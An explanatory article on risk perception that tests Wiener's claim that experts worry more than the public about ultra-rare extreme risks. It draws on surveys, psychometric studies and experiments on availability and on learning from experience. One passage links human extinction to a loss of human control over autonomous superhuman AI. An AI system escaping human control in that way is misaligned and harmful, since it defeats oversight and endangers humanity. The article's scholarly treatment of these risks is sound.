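# How experts and the public judge artificial intelligence and other ultra-rare extreme risks, compared with routine risks

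## The claim that experts worry more than the public about the rarest dangers

Risk perception is the branch of psychology and policy research that studies how people judge dangers. For decades its best-known generalisation was that lay people worry more than experts about dangers that are easy to picture, such as a plane crash or a terrorist attack. This led to the argument that if the public worries more than the evidence warrants, governments that act on that worry will spend money in the wrong places.

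In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that the pattern reverses for the rarest and largest dangers, which worry experts more than the public. Jonathan Wiener teaches law and environmental policy at Duke University. He also presented the argument in a public lecture in Cambridge. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's notice of that lecture, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, he previously held posts at the White House and the US Department of Justice under the first President Bush and President Clinton.

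His title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which many people each gain by overusing a shared resource and together ruin it. Societies sometimes solve that problem by seeing the damage and learning to act together. They cannot learn this way from a disaster that has not happened yet and might leave few survivors. Wiener argues that people neglect such disasters because they lack remembered examples ("unavailability"), their concern does not grow with the number of lives at stake ("mass numbing"), and legal and political penalties are weak when a disaster would destroy those who could impose them ("underdeterrence").

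In the article's abstract, Wiener makes the claim about rare catastrophic risks as a class, without naming a particular hazard or citing a poll of experts or the public. The claim is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that may hold for only some hazards. Large asteroids, abrupt climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) are good test cases because specialists warn about each of them and pollsters have asked the public about them.

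### Three classes of risk

A *routine risk* is a familiar hazard that causes harm often enough to count, such as road accidents or smoking. A *vivid risk* is a rare hazard that has occurred within living memory and is easy to picture, such as plane crashes or terrorist attacks. An *ultra-rare extreme risk* is a possible event that no living person has experienced and that could kill a large share of humanity.

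Solar storms show why both parts of that last definition matter. The strongest ones directly observed came in 1859 and 1921, so hardly anyone alive remembers one. In *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, Noy and Uher (2022) collect estimates that a repeat would cause trillions of dollars in losses through its effects on electricity grids. But it would not kill a large share of humanity, so it doesn't meet the definition. A flare 100,000 times stronger than the 1859 storm would, because it might destroy the ozone layer. One estimate is that such flares occur once every 20 million years.

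A risk can therefore be classified only when the size of the event is stated, because the same hazard can produce both familiar and unfamiliar events. Seasonal influenza is routine. COVID-19 is within everyone's memory, though practically every country was unprepared for it, as Noy and Uher point out. No living person has seen a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. Climate change likewise includes both familiar heat waves and an abrupt shift that people have not experienced. People have already encountered fraud and error involving AI, but not the extreme case, which *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, links most directly to a loss of human control over artificial general intelligence, meaning an autonomous system with superhuman ability to plan.

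Nuclear war is the hardest risk to classify. A few people still remember Hiroshima, but nobody has lived through a large exchange between nuclear powers, so such an exchange meets the definition of ultra-rare and extreme. Yet it may not be very improbable. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, thinks the annual risk is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. "Ultra-rare" therefore has to mean rare in human experience, whatever the probability. Official practice is no stricter. When US emergency planners asked for an assessment of global catastrophic risk, RAND (2024) put AI in the same report as nuclear war, supervolcanoes, the worst pandemics, abrupt climate change and collisions with asteroids or comets.

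### Expected loss, and what an average hides

To compare such different dangers, analysts usually start from *expected loss*. They multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. If only one outcome matters, the expected loss is its probability times its harm.

Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year. An event with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths a year. By expected deaths, road traffic is about 150 times worse, so this measure supports a person who worries about traffic and never about extinction.

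However, this comparison depends heavily on the assumed one-in-a-million chance. The two hazards have equal expected deaths when the yearly chance of the extreme event is 1.2 million road deaths divided by 8 billion people, or about one in 6,700. Specialists can't estimate the chance of extinction by counting past cases, as they can for road deaths, and for many hazards of this kind they could not rule out a figure above or below one in 6,700.

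An average of 8,000 deaths a year also hides how the deaths from the extreme event would be distributed. In nearly every year the event kills nobody, and the chance that it happens at all in a century is about one in ten thousand, so almost everyone who judges it by the record will find no deaths. The figure of 8 billion also leaves out people not yet born. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, whereas a world that loses 1.2 million people a year to traffic can still go on to build safer roads. Rendall makes this point about large-scale nuclear war, where much of the harm would fall on future generations. Whether those lives should be counted is an ethical question that no survey of experts can answer.

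Noy and Uher raise a more technical difficulty, which they take from the economist Martin Weitzman. Suppose that each step up in severity multiplies the harm by ten. If each step is also a hundred times less likely than the one before, it adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss, and the worst cases hardly matter. If each step is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the expected loss depends almost entirely on the worst cases. Deaths cannot exceed the population, so expected deaths have a limit, but in the second case they still depend mostly on the outcomes for which there is the least evidence.

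In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) draws a working rule from the same trade-off, with recent arguments about AI in mind. The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose a government ignores any risk with an expected loss below 80 deaths a year. It can then ignore an accident that would kill 8,000 people if the yearly chance is under one in a hundred. For an event that would kill 8 billion, the yearly chance has to be under one in a hundred million. Two people who agree that a disaster is "very unlikely" may therefore still disagree about whether it is unlikely enough to ignore.

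### Four things that go by the name of risk appraisal

The claim that one group is more "concerned" than another about a danger can mean at least four things. The group may give the event a higher *probability*, feel more *worry* about it, *rank* it higher against other dangers, or make a stronger *demand for action*, usually that a government spend money or forbid something. A group that is higher on one of these risk appraisals is often not higher on the others.

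The best illustration is a survey from Donald Trump's first presidency, in which the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman asked 3,000 Americans to compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs on several scales (*Priorities for Preventive Action*). The correlation between the deaths people attributed to each risk and the deaths it actually caused was 0.82, so the respondents had a good idea of what kills Americans. But they gave that knowledge little weight when they said which risks the government should put first. Their judgements about whether victims deserved protection and whether the government was responsible for addressing the risk explained their priorities better.

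Friedman's rankings for eight of the risks show how far the scales diverge (1 is the highest of 100):

| Risk | Perceived deaths | Worry | Priority for government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1 | 68 | 45 |
| Car accidents | 5 | 10 | 48 |
| Terrorism | 51 | 2 | 3 |
| Pandemics | 82 | 23 | 37 |
| Climate change | 89 | 46 | 38 |
| Artificial intelligence | 96 | 90 | 88 |
| Nuclear war | 98 | 7 | 21 |
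| Asteroid collision | 99 | 95 | 97 |

The rows for AI and asteroids look just as Wiener would predict, but the row for nuclear war does not. Respondents knew that nuclear war was killing almost nobody, yet it came seventh for worry, ahead of car accidents, so people can fear a danger that almost none of them have experienced. Friedman had no matching sample of experts, so the table shows only the public's views, and its AI row predates the chatbots that made the technology familiar. Still, Rethink Priorities (2024) has since found a similar gap among extreme risks in Britain, where the public was substantially less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate.

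Nuclear war also shows that the public and specialists can roughly agree on how likely a danger is but disagree on how much priority it deserves. Rendall cites two online surveys from 2018 in which Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime close to 50%. If the yearly risk were one in a hundred, the chance over fifty years would be about 40%. The public's estimate is therefore not extreme by specialists' standards, although, as Rendall grants, it surely includes fear of nuclear terrorism. But the public did not share the specialists' sense of priority. In mid-2022, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem by a sizable margin. Researchers in the 1980s had found the same priorities and asked people to explain them. The most common answer was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future,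 while unemployment and inflation were already happening.

Worry is hard to measure, even when a poll measures nothing else, because asking people about a danger can frighten them. Rendall mentions a European study in which 39% agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about nuclear war, while 80% agreed at least partly that the prospect frightened them, so some respondents must have agreed with both.

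People's probability estimates and their worry may differ partly because they come from different sources. Weber (2006), writing on global warming, says people can come to feel at risk through personal exposure to the harm or through statistical summaries, which experts typically provide. She thinks the summaries have a much weaker effect. If so, an astronomer could convince an audience of the exact odds of an impact without making them worry.

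### Who counts as an expert

The meaning of "expert" is no clearer. In the studies that bear on Wiener's claim, it most often means a *domain expert*, a person with professional knowledge of the hazard, whether or not they have a record of accurate forecasts. Some recent studies also question *superforecasters*, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Neither qualification quite fits the task of judging ultra-rare extreme risks. Superforecasters' records come from short-run questions, and domain experts usually know only one part of how a hazard would lead to disaster. An astronomer can say how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth, but how many people would starve afterwards depends on dust, harvests and trade. Likewise, a researcher who trains AI systems knows a great deal about those systems but may know no more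 than other people about how governments and armies would use them.

Officials who are not specialists in any hazard can also be pessimistic about their own readiness. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with 16 people in AI or biotechnology policy roles, including civil servants at the United Nations, the European Commission and the US Congress. Scepticism about present arrangements was widespread, and several interviewees thought that governments improve their defences only after a disaster. The sample was small and recruitment began with the researchers' own contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common such views are, but they do show that some officials, as well as experts, worry about preparedness.

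Public warnings are even weaker evidence of what a profession believes. *Extinction of the human species* cites the 2023 open letter on extinction risk from AI, which many leading technologists signed. The letter shows that serious people hold this view, but not how many others declined to sign or were never asked. Finding that out requires a survey with a known sample.

Experts also disagree about how much an uneventful past shows about risk. Rendall criticises the strategy scholars Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman for treating the absence of nuclear conflict since 1945 as a sign that deterrence is reliable. A simple calculation supports his objection. If the annual risk of nuclear war were one in a hundred, the chance of 75 years without one would still be about 47%. At one in a thousand, it would be about 93%. The record since 1945 is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure,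 and specialists who start from different assumptions can examine it without changing their views.

### The claim as four premises

With the terms fixed, the argument that grew out of Wiener's article breaks into four premises:

1. The public worries more than experts about vivid risks.
2. Experts worry more than the public about ultra-rare extreme risks.
3. Psychology and incentives explain the reversal.
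4. Precaution against ultra-rare extreme risks should therefore not wait for public demand.

Both opening claims are factual ones about experts and the public. Each could hold for how much people worry but not for the probabilities they estimate, or hold in one decade but not the next. Evidence for one doesn't support the other, since a public that overrates terrorism might also overrate asteroids. Zeckhauser and Sunstein give a credible reason to expect this, which they call "probability neglect": people facing a fearsome but extremely unlikely harm give up too much to avoid it. If that tendency prevailed, the least likely dangers would alarm the public too much, and the reversal, in which experts worry more than the public, would never appear. Wiener's prediction depends on the danger not frightening people at all, which seems true of asteroids in Friedman's survey but not of nuclear war.

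The explanation in the third premise is needed only where experts do worry more than the public. People may instead rank a danger low because they think nothing can be done about it, or because they have heard the experts and disagree.

A gap between experts and the public does not show which of them is right, so it supports precaution only on the further assumption that the experts' judgment is the better guide. Wiener's own case for acting early is that people cannot learn from a catastrophe by living through it. That reason would hold even if the public were as worried as the experts.

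## Familiar and vivid risks: how experts and the public differ

The first premise is that the public worries more than experts about vivid risks. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wrote that one of the most perplexing problems in the study of risk is that dangers technical experts consider relatively minor often arouse strong public concern. Much of the evidence came from a small group of psychologists in Eugene, Oregon. In the 1970s they asked people how many Americans die of various causes and, in separate studies, how risky various activities seem. Only the studies of activities also surveyed experts, and those included only a small number of them.

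### Judging causes of death

For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues arranged 41 causes of death in 106 pairs. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. People usually picked the right cause if it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but only a fifth of the students knew that strokes kill more people than all accidents combined. Estimates of the ratios were much less accurate, and the median student's were wrong by a factor of about 22.

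In a further experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths directly. The researchers gave each student one true figure as a guide, either 50,000 deaths from motor vehicle accidents or 1,000 from electrocution. Students who received the smaller number generally gave smaller estimates for everything else. Those who received the larger one gave these averages (geometric means, which reduce the pull of extreme answers):

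| Cause | Recorded deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

These students overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common ones. They thought smallpox killed 88 Americans a year, though it had killed none since 1949.

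The second bias was to give higher estimates for dramatic causes of death than for less dramatic ones that killed similar numbers. The students thought homicide killed four times as many people as diabetes, when it actually killed half as many. They exaggerated homicide only relative to diabetes, since they put murders at less than half their true number.

News coverage was an obvious possible cause of these misjudgments. Lichtenstein and colleagues found no reports of deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer, in 184 days of the Eugene newspaper. The newspaper reported homicides almost ten times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a follow-up in which Combs and Slovic found much the same slant in two newspapers on opposite coasts. The number of deaths these newspapers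 reported from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with the number people estimated, and the correlation rose above 0.80 once the researchers held the true death rates constant. But editors may print what readers already care about, and Slovic and colleagues caution that the influence could run in either direction.

Knowing about the bias did not help people correct it. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed a new group of students some badly misjudged pairs, together with the earlier answers, and explained how publicity and memorable cases had probably misled people. On average, 54% of the students' answers were closer to the truth than the earlier ones, compared with 52% without the explanation.

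These experiments compare the public's estimates with official statistics, and no experts took part. They also leave unclear how people judge the rarest dangers. The researchers deliberately left out obscure causes, so people had heard of even the rarest ones on the list. If people overestimated the rarest dangers as they do other rare causes, they would overestimate the risk of extinction too.

### The psychometric model

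The second line of research treats perceived risk as a quantity that rating scales can measure, and its results make up the *psychometric model*. In its founding study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), people ranked 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, skiing, handguns and nuclear power, by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so something twice as risky received a 20.

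They then rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well those exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, whether a careful person can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction", and how likely it is to be fatal if something goes wrong.

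The nine sets of answers overlapped heavily. People tended to rate voluntary risks as controllable and well understood, for instance. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups ratings which rise and fall together and replaces each group with one underlying dimension. Two dimensions were enough to summarise the nine ratings. *Dread risk* covers hazards that seem catastrophic, certain to kill and frightening at gut level. *Unknown risk* covers those that seem new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. The ratings that make up each dimension vary between studies. Involuntary exposure counted towards unknown risk in 1978, for example, and lack of control became part of dread in later studies.

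The comparison with experts appeared a year later in *Rating the Risks*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. Three lay groups took part, namely League of Women Voters members, students and members of the Active Club, a service club for business people. The fourth group consisted of 15 people who worked professionally on risk. Some of their rankings were as follows (1 is the riskiest of 30):

| Activity or technology | League | Students | Active Club | Experts |
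|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Commercial aviation | 17 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

Nuclear power fits the first premise, but commercial aviation does not. Plane crashes are a standard example of a vivid risk, yet all four groups put aviation in almost the same place. The lay groups also disagreed with one another. Nuclear power and pesticides alarmed the Active Club much less than they alarmed the students.

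The groups seem to have meant different things by "risk". The experts' ratings correlated at 0.92 with technical estimates of yearly deaths, which the researchers found for 25 of the items, so for experts a risky activity was more or less one that kills many people a year. For the lay groups the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62. The researchers could predict the League's and the students' ratings almost perfectly by combining deaths in an average year with how much people dreaded a hazard, how often its accidents kill, and how many would die in a disastrous year. None of the nine characteristics predicted the experts' ratings.

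### Nuclear power before any disaster

Lay people thought nuclear power killed few Americans in an ordinary year, but it stood out from other risks because they could imagine a disaster. The researchers asked how many times higher the death toll would be in an especially bad year. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter gave answers that implied at least 100,000. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year with 100 reactors running. That is an average of less than 0.002 prompt deaths a year from such an accident.

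The government's figure is too incomplete and uncertain to show that the public's is wrong. The 3,300 leaves out people who would die of cancer years later. An official review in 1978 concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty, by an amount the reviewers couldn't specify. According to Slovic and colleagues, the physicist John Holdren went further. He argued that reactors are so complicated that the chance of a serious mistake in the safety analysis is far greater than the tiny probability the analysis produces.

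The first psychometric study appeared the year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when opposition was already delaying new nuclear plants. No reactor had killed anywhere near 100,000 people. The public therefore feared a catastrophe that nobody had experienced, while most experts did not, which is the opposite of what Wiener expects for dangers of this kind. The best defence of his position is that people were remembering something else. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people dreaded power stations but not X-rays, which also expose them to radiation, because they associated the stations with nuclear weapons. If so, an unprecedented danger can become vivid by resembling something people remember.

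### Where the public is the calmer side

Experts in the 1979 study rated surgery, swimming, X-rays and electric power as riskier than the lay groups did. These are ordinary parts of life that kill people in small numbers.

The lay groups ranked motor vehicles almost as high as the experts did, so they knew that cars are dangerous to society, but they discounted the danger to themselves. Most drivers believe they are better than average, and each safe trip seems to confirm it. Only about one trip in 3.5 million ends in a fatal accident, which makes it look reasonable not to wear a seat belt. Over 50 years and some 40,000 trips, however, a person has about a 1% chance of dying in a crash and a one-in-three chance of at least one disabling injury. In a small pilot study, people who were asked to think about a lifetime of driving became more favourable to seat belts, though Slovic and colleagues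 did not know whether they would actually wear them. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, an article about later research on some 90 hazards, notes that cars arouse few of the feelings that nuclear power does, even though they kill far more people each year.

The best-known comparison in government comes from *Unfinished Business*, a 1987 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency. About 75 of the agency's managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems by the harm that remained under existing controls. They put indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and causes lung cancer, near the top for cancer risk. They also rated global warming and the thinning of the ozone layer as serious. In opinion polls, the public ranked chemical waste sites high and radon low. The agency admitted that its priorities matched public opinion better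 than they matched its staff's estimates of risk. In 1990, *Reducing Risk*, a report by the agency's outside scientific advisers, broadly supported the staff's judgments. It ranked oil spills, which television news often covered, among the lesser threats to nature.

The agency's specialists were therefore more worried than the public about some problems and less worried about others. The data were thin for many of the 31 problems, so the specialists had to fill the gaps with judgement when ranking them. They had also agreed to ignore whether people chose a risk and whether it fell unfairly on some of them, though a family living beside a waste dump might reasonably care about both.

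Radon also fits the psychometric model poorly, because it shows that frightening characteristics do not always produce fear. It is invisible, radioactive, deadly and slow to act, so it should rate as frightening on several of the nine scales, yet most householders ignored it. Perhaps this is because radon is natural and comes with the family home, so there is nobody to be angry with.

In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked why the United States had responded so aggressively to terrorism and done so little about climate change. The Iraq war alone had by then cost the country more than it could have expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Sunstein thinks Americans were making a rough cost-benefit calculation. Measures against terrorism seemed likely to protect them soon at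 a bearable cost, whereas cutting emissions would mostly benefit foreigners and later generations. The attacks of September 2001 distorted the calculation because they left images that came easily to mind and provoked an outrage that no heat wave had.

Friedman's respondents likewise worried far more about terrorism than about climate change. But neither Sunstein nor Friedman had a sample of experts to compare with the public. Sunstein also reasoned partly from the government's actions, and a war is poor evidence of how worried voters are. The comparison is good evidence that a vivid risk can crowd out concern about a slower one, but it doesn't establish that terrorism specialists were less worried than everyone else.

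### How much is known about the experts

The most damaging criticism of the first premise is that hardly anyone has properly tested its claim about experts. In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) found only nine empirical studies that compared experts with the public, and concluded that these contained little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses, such as using 15 experts from assorted fields to represent expert opinion on 30 hazards. In later studies, the experts differed from the public in ways other than expertise that are known to affect judgements of risk.

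One study compared how experts and lay people judged the millennium bug, the fault that people expected to disable computers on 1 January 2000. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) reports that 93% of the study's experts were men, compared with 63% of its lay sample, and 88% had a higher education, compared with 41%. If such experts worry less, the reason could be their sex or schooling rather than their knowledge of computers.

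Thomson and colleagues accept the criticism but point out a drawback of matching. Computer experts are mostly young, educated men, so a sample of them matched to the general public would not represent the profession. Researchers can leave the samples unmatched if they want to know whether governments hear different views from their advisers than from their voters. But they need matched samples to claim that knowledge *causes* the difference, or that the public would agree with the experts if it knew more.

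Two later studies partly answered Rowe and Wright. The first, *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* by Wright, Bolger and Rowe, compared how insurance underwriters and university students judged life-threatening events. The underwriters were only modestly more accurate, and both groups overestimated in similar ways.

In the second, Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all men from the same military schools. The trainees gave significantly higher risk ratings to five of 13 possible incidents, such as lightning strikes (69 out of 100, against 49 from the experienced pilots). Four of those five were among the least frequent incidents, and the experienced pilots' ratings followed the true frequencies more closely. This fits the first premise, since the people with less experience were more alarmed by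 rare events and less accurate about them. However, the sample was small, and the trainees were not ordinary members of the public. Among the experienced pilots, those with more flying hours also chose riskier options in imaginary scenarios, possibly from overconfidence.

Thomson and colleagues draw on an earlier analysis by Bolger and Wright, who found that professional judgement tends to be good when the task resembles the expert's daily work and the expert regularly learns whether past judgements were right. Weather forecasters meet both conditions. Helicopter accidents are much rarer than rain, but an official committee investigates each one and every pilot hears the results. Most experts on catastrophe lack such feedback, and human extinction has no past cases to investigate.

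When experts have to go beyond their data, they can be as overconfident as anyone. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but it fell outside all seven ranges.

The psychometric model's account of the public has held up better than its account of experts. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with the same 30 items and nine scales, using 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. People's ranking of the risks had barely changed in 35 years, and the same two dimensions still explained it, though dread now had more influence. Nuclear power ranked second, behind handguns. The original participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters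 and their husbands, so the pattern was evidently not peculiar to that group. But Fox-Glassman and Weber did not question experts, so their results do not address Rowe and Wright's criticism.

### What the model predicts for artificial intelligence

This better-supported half is a problem for Wiener's argument. A loss of human control over AI, the extreme case, should rate close to nuclear power on almost all of the nine scales. It would be new, most people would not have volunteered for it, science does not understand it well, people could not protect themselves by being careful, and it could kill very many people at once. The psychometric model therefore predicts that the public will be strongly concerned about it, whereas Wiener's argument predicts indifference.

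Friedman's respondents worried little about AI in the years before chatbots, but this doesn't settle the matter in Wiener's favour, because the model can't predict when people will begin to dread a hazard. Dread is one of its nine ratings, so it can predict only that people who already dread a hazard will call it risky. People never really came to dread radon, but they dreaded nuclear power before any reactor had caused a disaster, apparently because they were already thinking of the atomic bomb.

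The experts in the two premises also cannot be judging risk by the same measure. Those of 1979 ranked hazards by expected annual deaths, a method that gives no definite answer for an event with no past cases and no agreed probability. An expert who warns of extinction from AI has to give weight to a disaster that has never happened, much as the League of Women Voters did with nuclear power. Brauner and colleagues have since applied psychometric scales to AI. If people have come to dread AI as they dreaded nuclear reactors, the public should be at least as worried as the experts, and there would be no reversal to explain.

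## Why a danger no one has experienced may draw little concern

The third premise is that psychology and incentives explain why experts worry more than the public about ultra-rare extreme risks. To explain this gap, a bias or incentive must lower the public's concern more than that of experts. Most of the relevant experiments tested only lay people, usually students, so they can show at most that a bias lowers the public's concern, not that it affects experts less.

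### No examples to remember

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) describes a classic demonstration in which most people guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. The opposite is true, but words are easier to recall by their first letter.

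Psychologists usually cite the availability heuristic to explain why people overestimate how often dramatic causes of death, such as homicide, occur. Wiener uses "unavailability" for the reverse case, in which people have no examples of a danger to recall and so judge it to be small or never think of it.

The best real-world evidence comes from floods. Yudkowsky notes that people refuse flood insurance even when subsidies make it much cheaper than the losses it covers. He cites a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who thought that people living on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience" and treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. Later research found that dams and levees stopped the regular small floods but could still raise average yearly losses, because people took fewer precautions and the occasional large flood then did so much damage.

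Decades without a disaster, such as those since 1945 without a nuclear war, are weak evidence of how likely a rare disaster is. If a disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, a person has about a 93% chance (0.999 to the 70th power) of living 70 years without seeing it. If the yearly chance is 1 in a million, the probability is about 99.99%. Someone who began by thinking the two yearly chances equally likely should, after 70 uneventful years, favour the lower one by only about 52 to 48. But a person who judges by remembered examples has none in either case, and will treat a risk of 1 in 1,000 much like one a thousand times smaller.

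People who have never experienced a hazard can usually learn about it from others. Someone whose house has never burned down has probably heard of one that did. But a worldwide catastrophe happens to everyone or to no one, so all 8 billion people share a single history to learn from. Extinction is even harder to learn about because no one would survive to remember it. Yudkowsky mentions one possible near miss, the eruption of the Toba volcano around 73,000 BCE. It may have left only a few thousand people alive, but it happened long before anyone could write about it.

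The main objection is that people can imagine things that have never happened. Many Americans feared a nuclear reactor disaster before there had been one. In a representative survey reported in *The Expectations Channel of Climate Change* (Dietrich, Müller and Schoenle, 2021), American consumers thought that climate change was quite likely to cause rare, costly disasters in the near future, and media coverage of such disasters raised their estimates by up to 7 percentage points. Wiener could reply that these consumers had seen plenty of hurricanes and floods on television. But then a danger's availability depends on whether people have something to picture, and news or fiction can make even an unprecedented danger available.

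Fiction does not always have this effect, as Wiener himself pointed out in his contribution to *Book Reviews* (2005). He was discussing *Catastrophe*, a book by the American judge Richard Posner about threats to human survival, and thought that Hollywood films about asteroid collisions made the danger seem silly to the public. People who have seen a dozen such films can easily picture an impact, but they may consider it as far-fetched as an alien invasion.

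### Learning from experience and from description

Other research compares people who read the odds of an event with people who have to discover them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), gave 100 Israeli students choices between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half of the students read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for money.

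The two groups made very different choices. For four of the six problems, the percentages who chose the first option were:

| First option | Second option | Read the odds | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Certain loss of 3 | 36 | 72 |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Certain win of 3 | 36 | 88 |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Certain win of 3 | 48 | 20 |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64 | 12 |

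The gamble in the first row most resembles a disaster. Most students who read about a 10% chance of a large loss paid a small certain price to avoid it, as if buying insurance. Most who learned about the gamble by sampling took the risk. This was surprising because *prospect theory*, the leading account of how people choose between gambles, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. Nearly all the evidence for the theory came from studies that told people the odds.

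Small samples explain much of the difference. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times, or each button about seven times. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Across the six problems, 78% of the sampling group saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability. Recent draws also counted for more than early ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Rare events have seldom happened recently, so this also makes people discount them.

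Hertwig and colleagues concluded that psychology needs two theories of risky choice, one for description and one for experience. Fox and Hadar (2006) disagreed in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*. They obtained the original data and replaced the true odds with the odds each student had seen. Most choices then fitted prospect theory. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities afterwards. The median correlation between the estimates and what the students had seen was 0.97. On this view, the students weighed rare events as prospect theory predicts, but many of them had never seen one.

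Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, as Fox and Hadar had argued, but some of it remained even in studies that practically eliminated sampling error.

For ultra-rare extreme risks, this dispute affects what experts can do about low public concern. People alive today have only a few decades of experience, and the catastrophe has not happened in that time. If this limited experience is the whole problem, experts can solve it by telling people the odds. But the odds alone may not be enough if people also give less weight to rare events that they know about but have not seen.

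An experiment by the psychologist Ben Newell and colleagues suggests that they are not. In a 2015 article for his university, UNSW Sydney, Newell describes a game in which people, mostly students, chose 400 times which of three villages to live in. One village was safe but earned players few points. Another earned them more, but in 10 of every 100 rounds a disaster hit a small proportion of its houses. In the third, a disaster struck only once in 100 rounds but hit many more houses, so the overall risk to a resident was the same as in the second. Everyone knew these odds from the start. Some players learned of a disaster only if it hit their own house, others if it hit anywhere in their village, and a third group if it hit either risky village.

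The players with the most information took the most risks. They seem to have learned mainly, from news of both risky villages, that nothing bad happens there on most days. Newell mentions a similar pattern in house sales after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, where buyers seemed less worried about earthquakes once information about where and how often they strike became public. He also warns against generalising too far from a game, in which players lost only points in a disaster.

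In this type of game, people do react strongly after a large disaster. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues analysed seven such experiments with 841 participants. A single large disaster made people more eager to leave a region than repeated small ones, even though the overall risk was the same. A government can use this reaction to prepare for the next earthquake, but the reaction comes too late if the first catastrophe kills most people.

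The difference between description and experience might also explain both of Wiener's patterns, in which experts are calmer than the public about some risks and more worried about others. Hertwig and colleagues use the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents read that figure, while doctors also remember hundreds of children who were fine, so the doctors worry less. Specialists in human extinction have no such reassuring cases to remember. They learn about extreme risks from models and calculations, which are descriptions, while other people mostly go by an uneventful past. This explanation is a conjecture, because Hertwig and colleagues tested students, not doctors or specialists in catastrophe.

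### Too much fear, or none

By contrast, Sunstein's idea of probability neglect implies that even a remote danger can draw strong concern, because people who are frightened enough of an outcome hardly consider how likely it is. The clearest demonstration is an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. They asked people what they would pay to avoid losing $20. The typical answer was $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. The probability made much less difference when the threat was a painful electric shock, for which the typical answers were $7 and $10.

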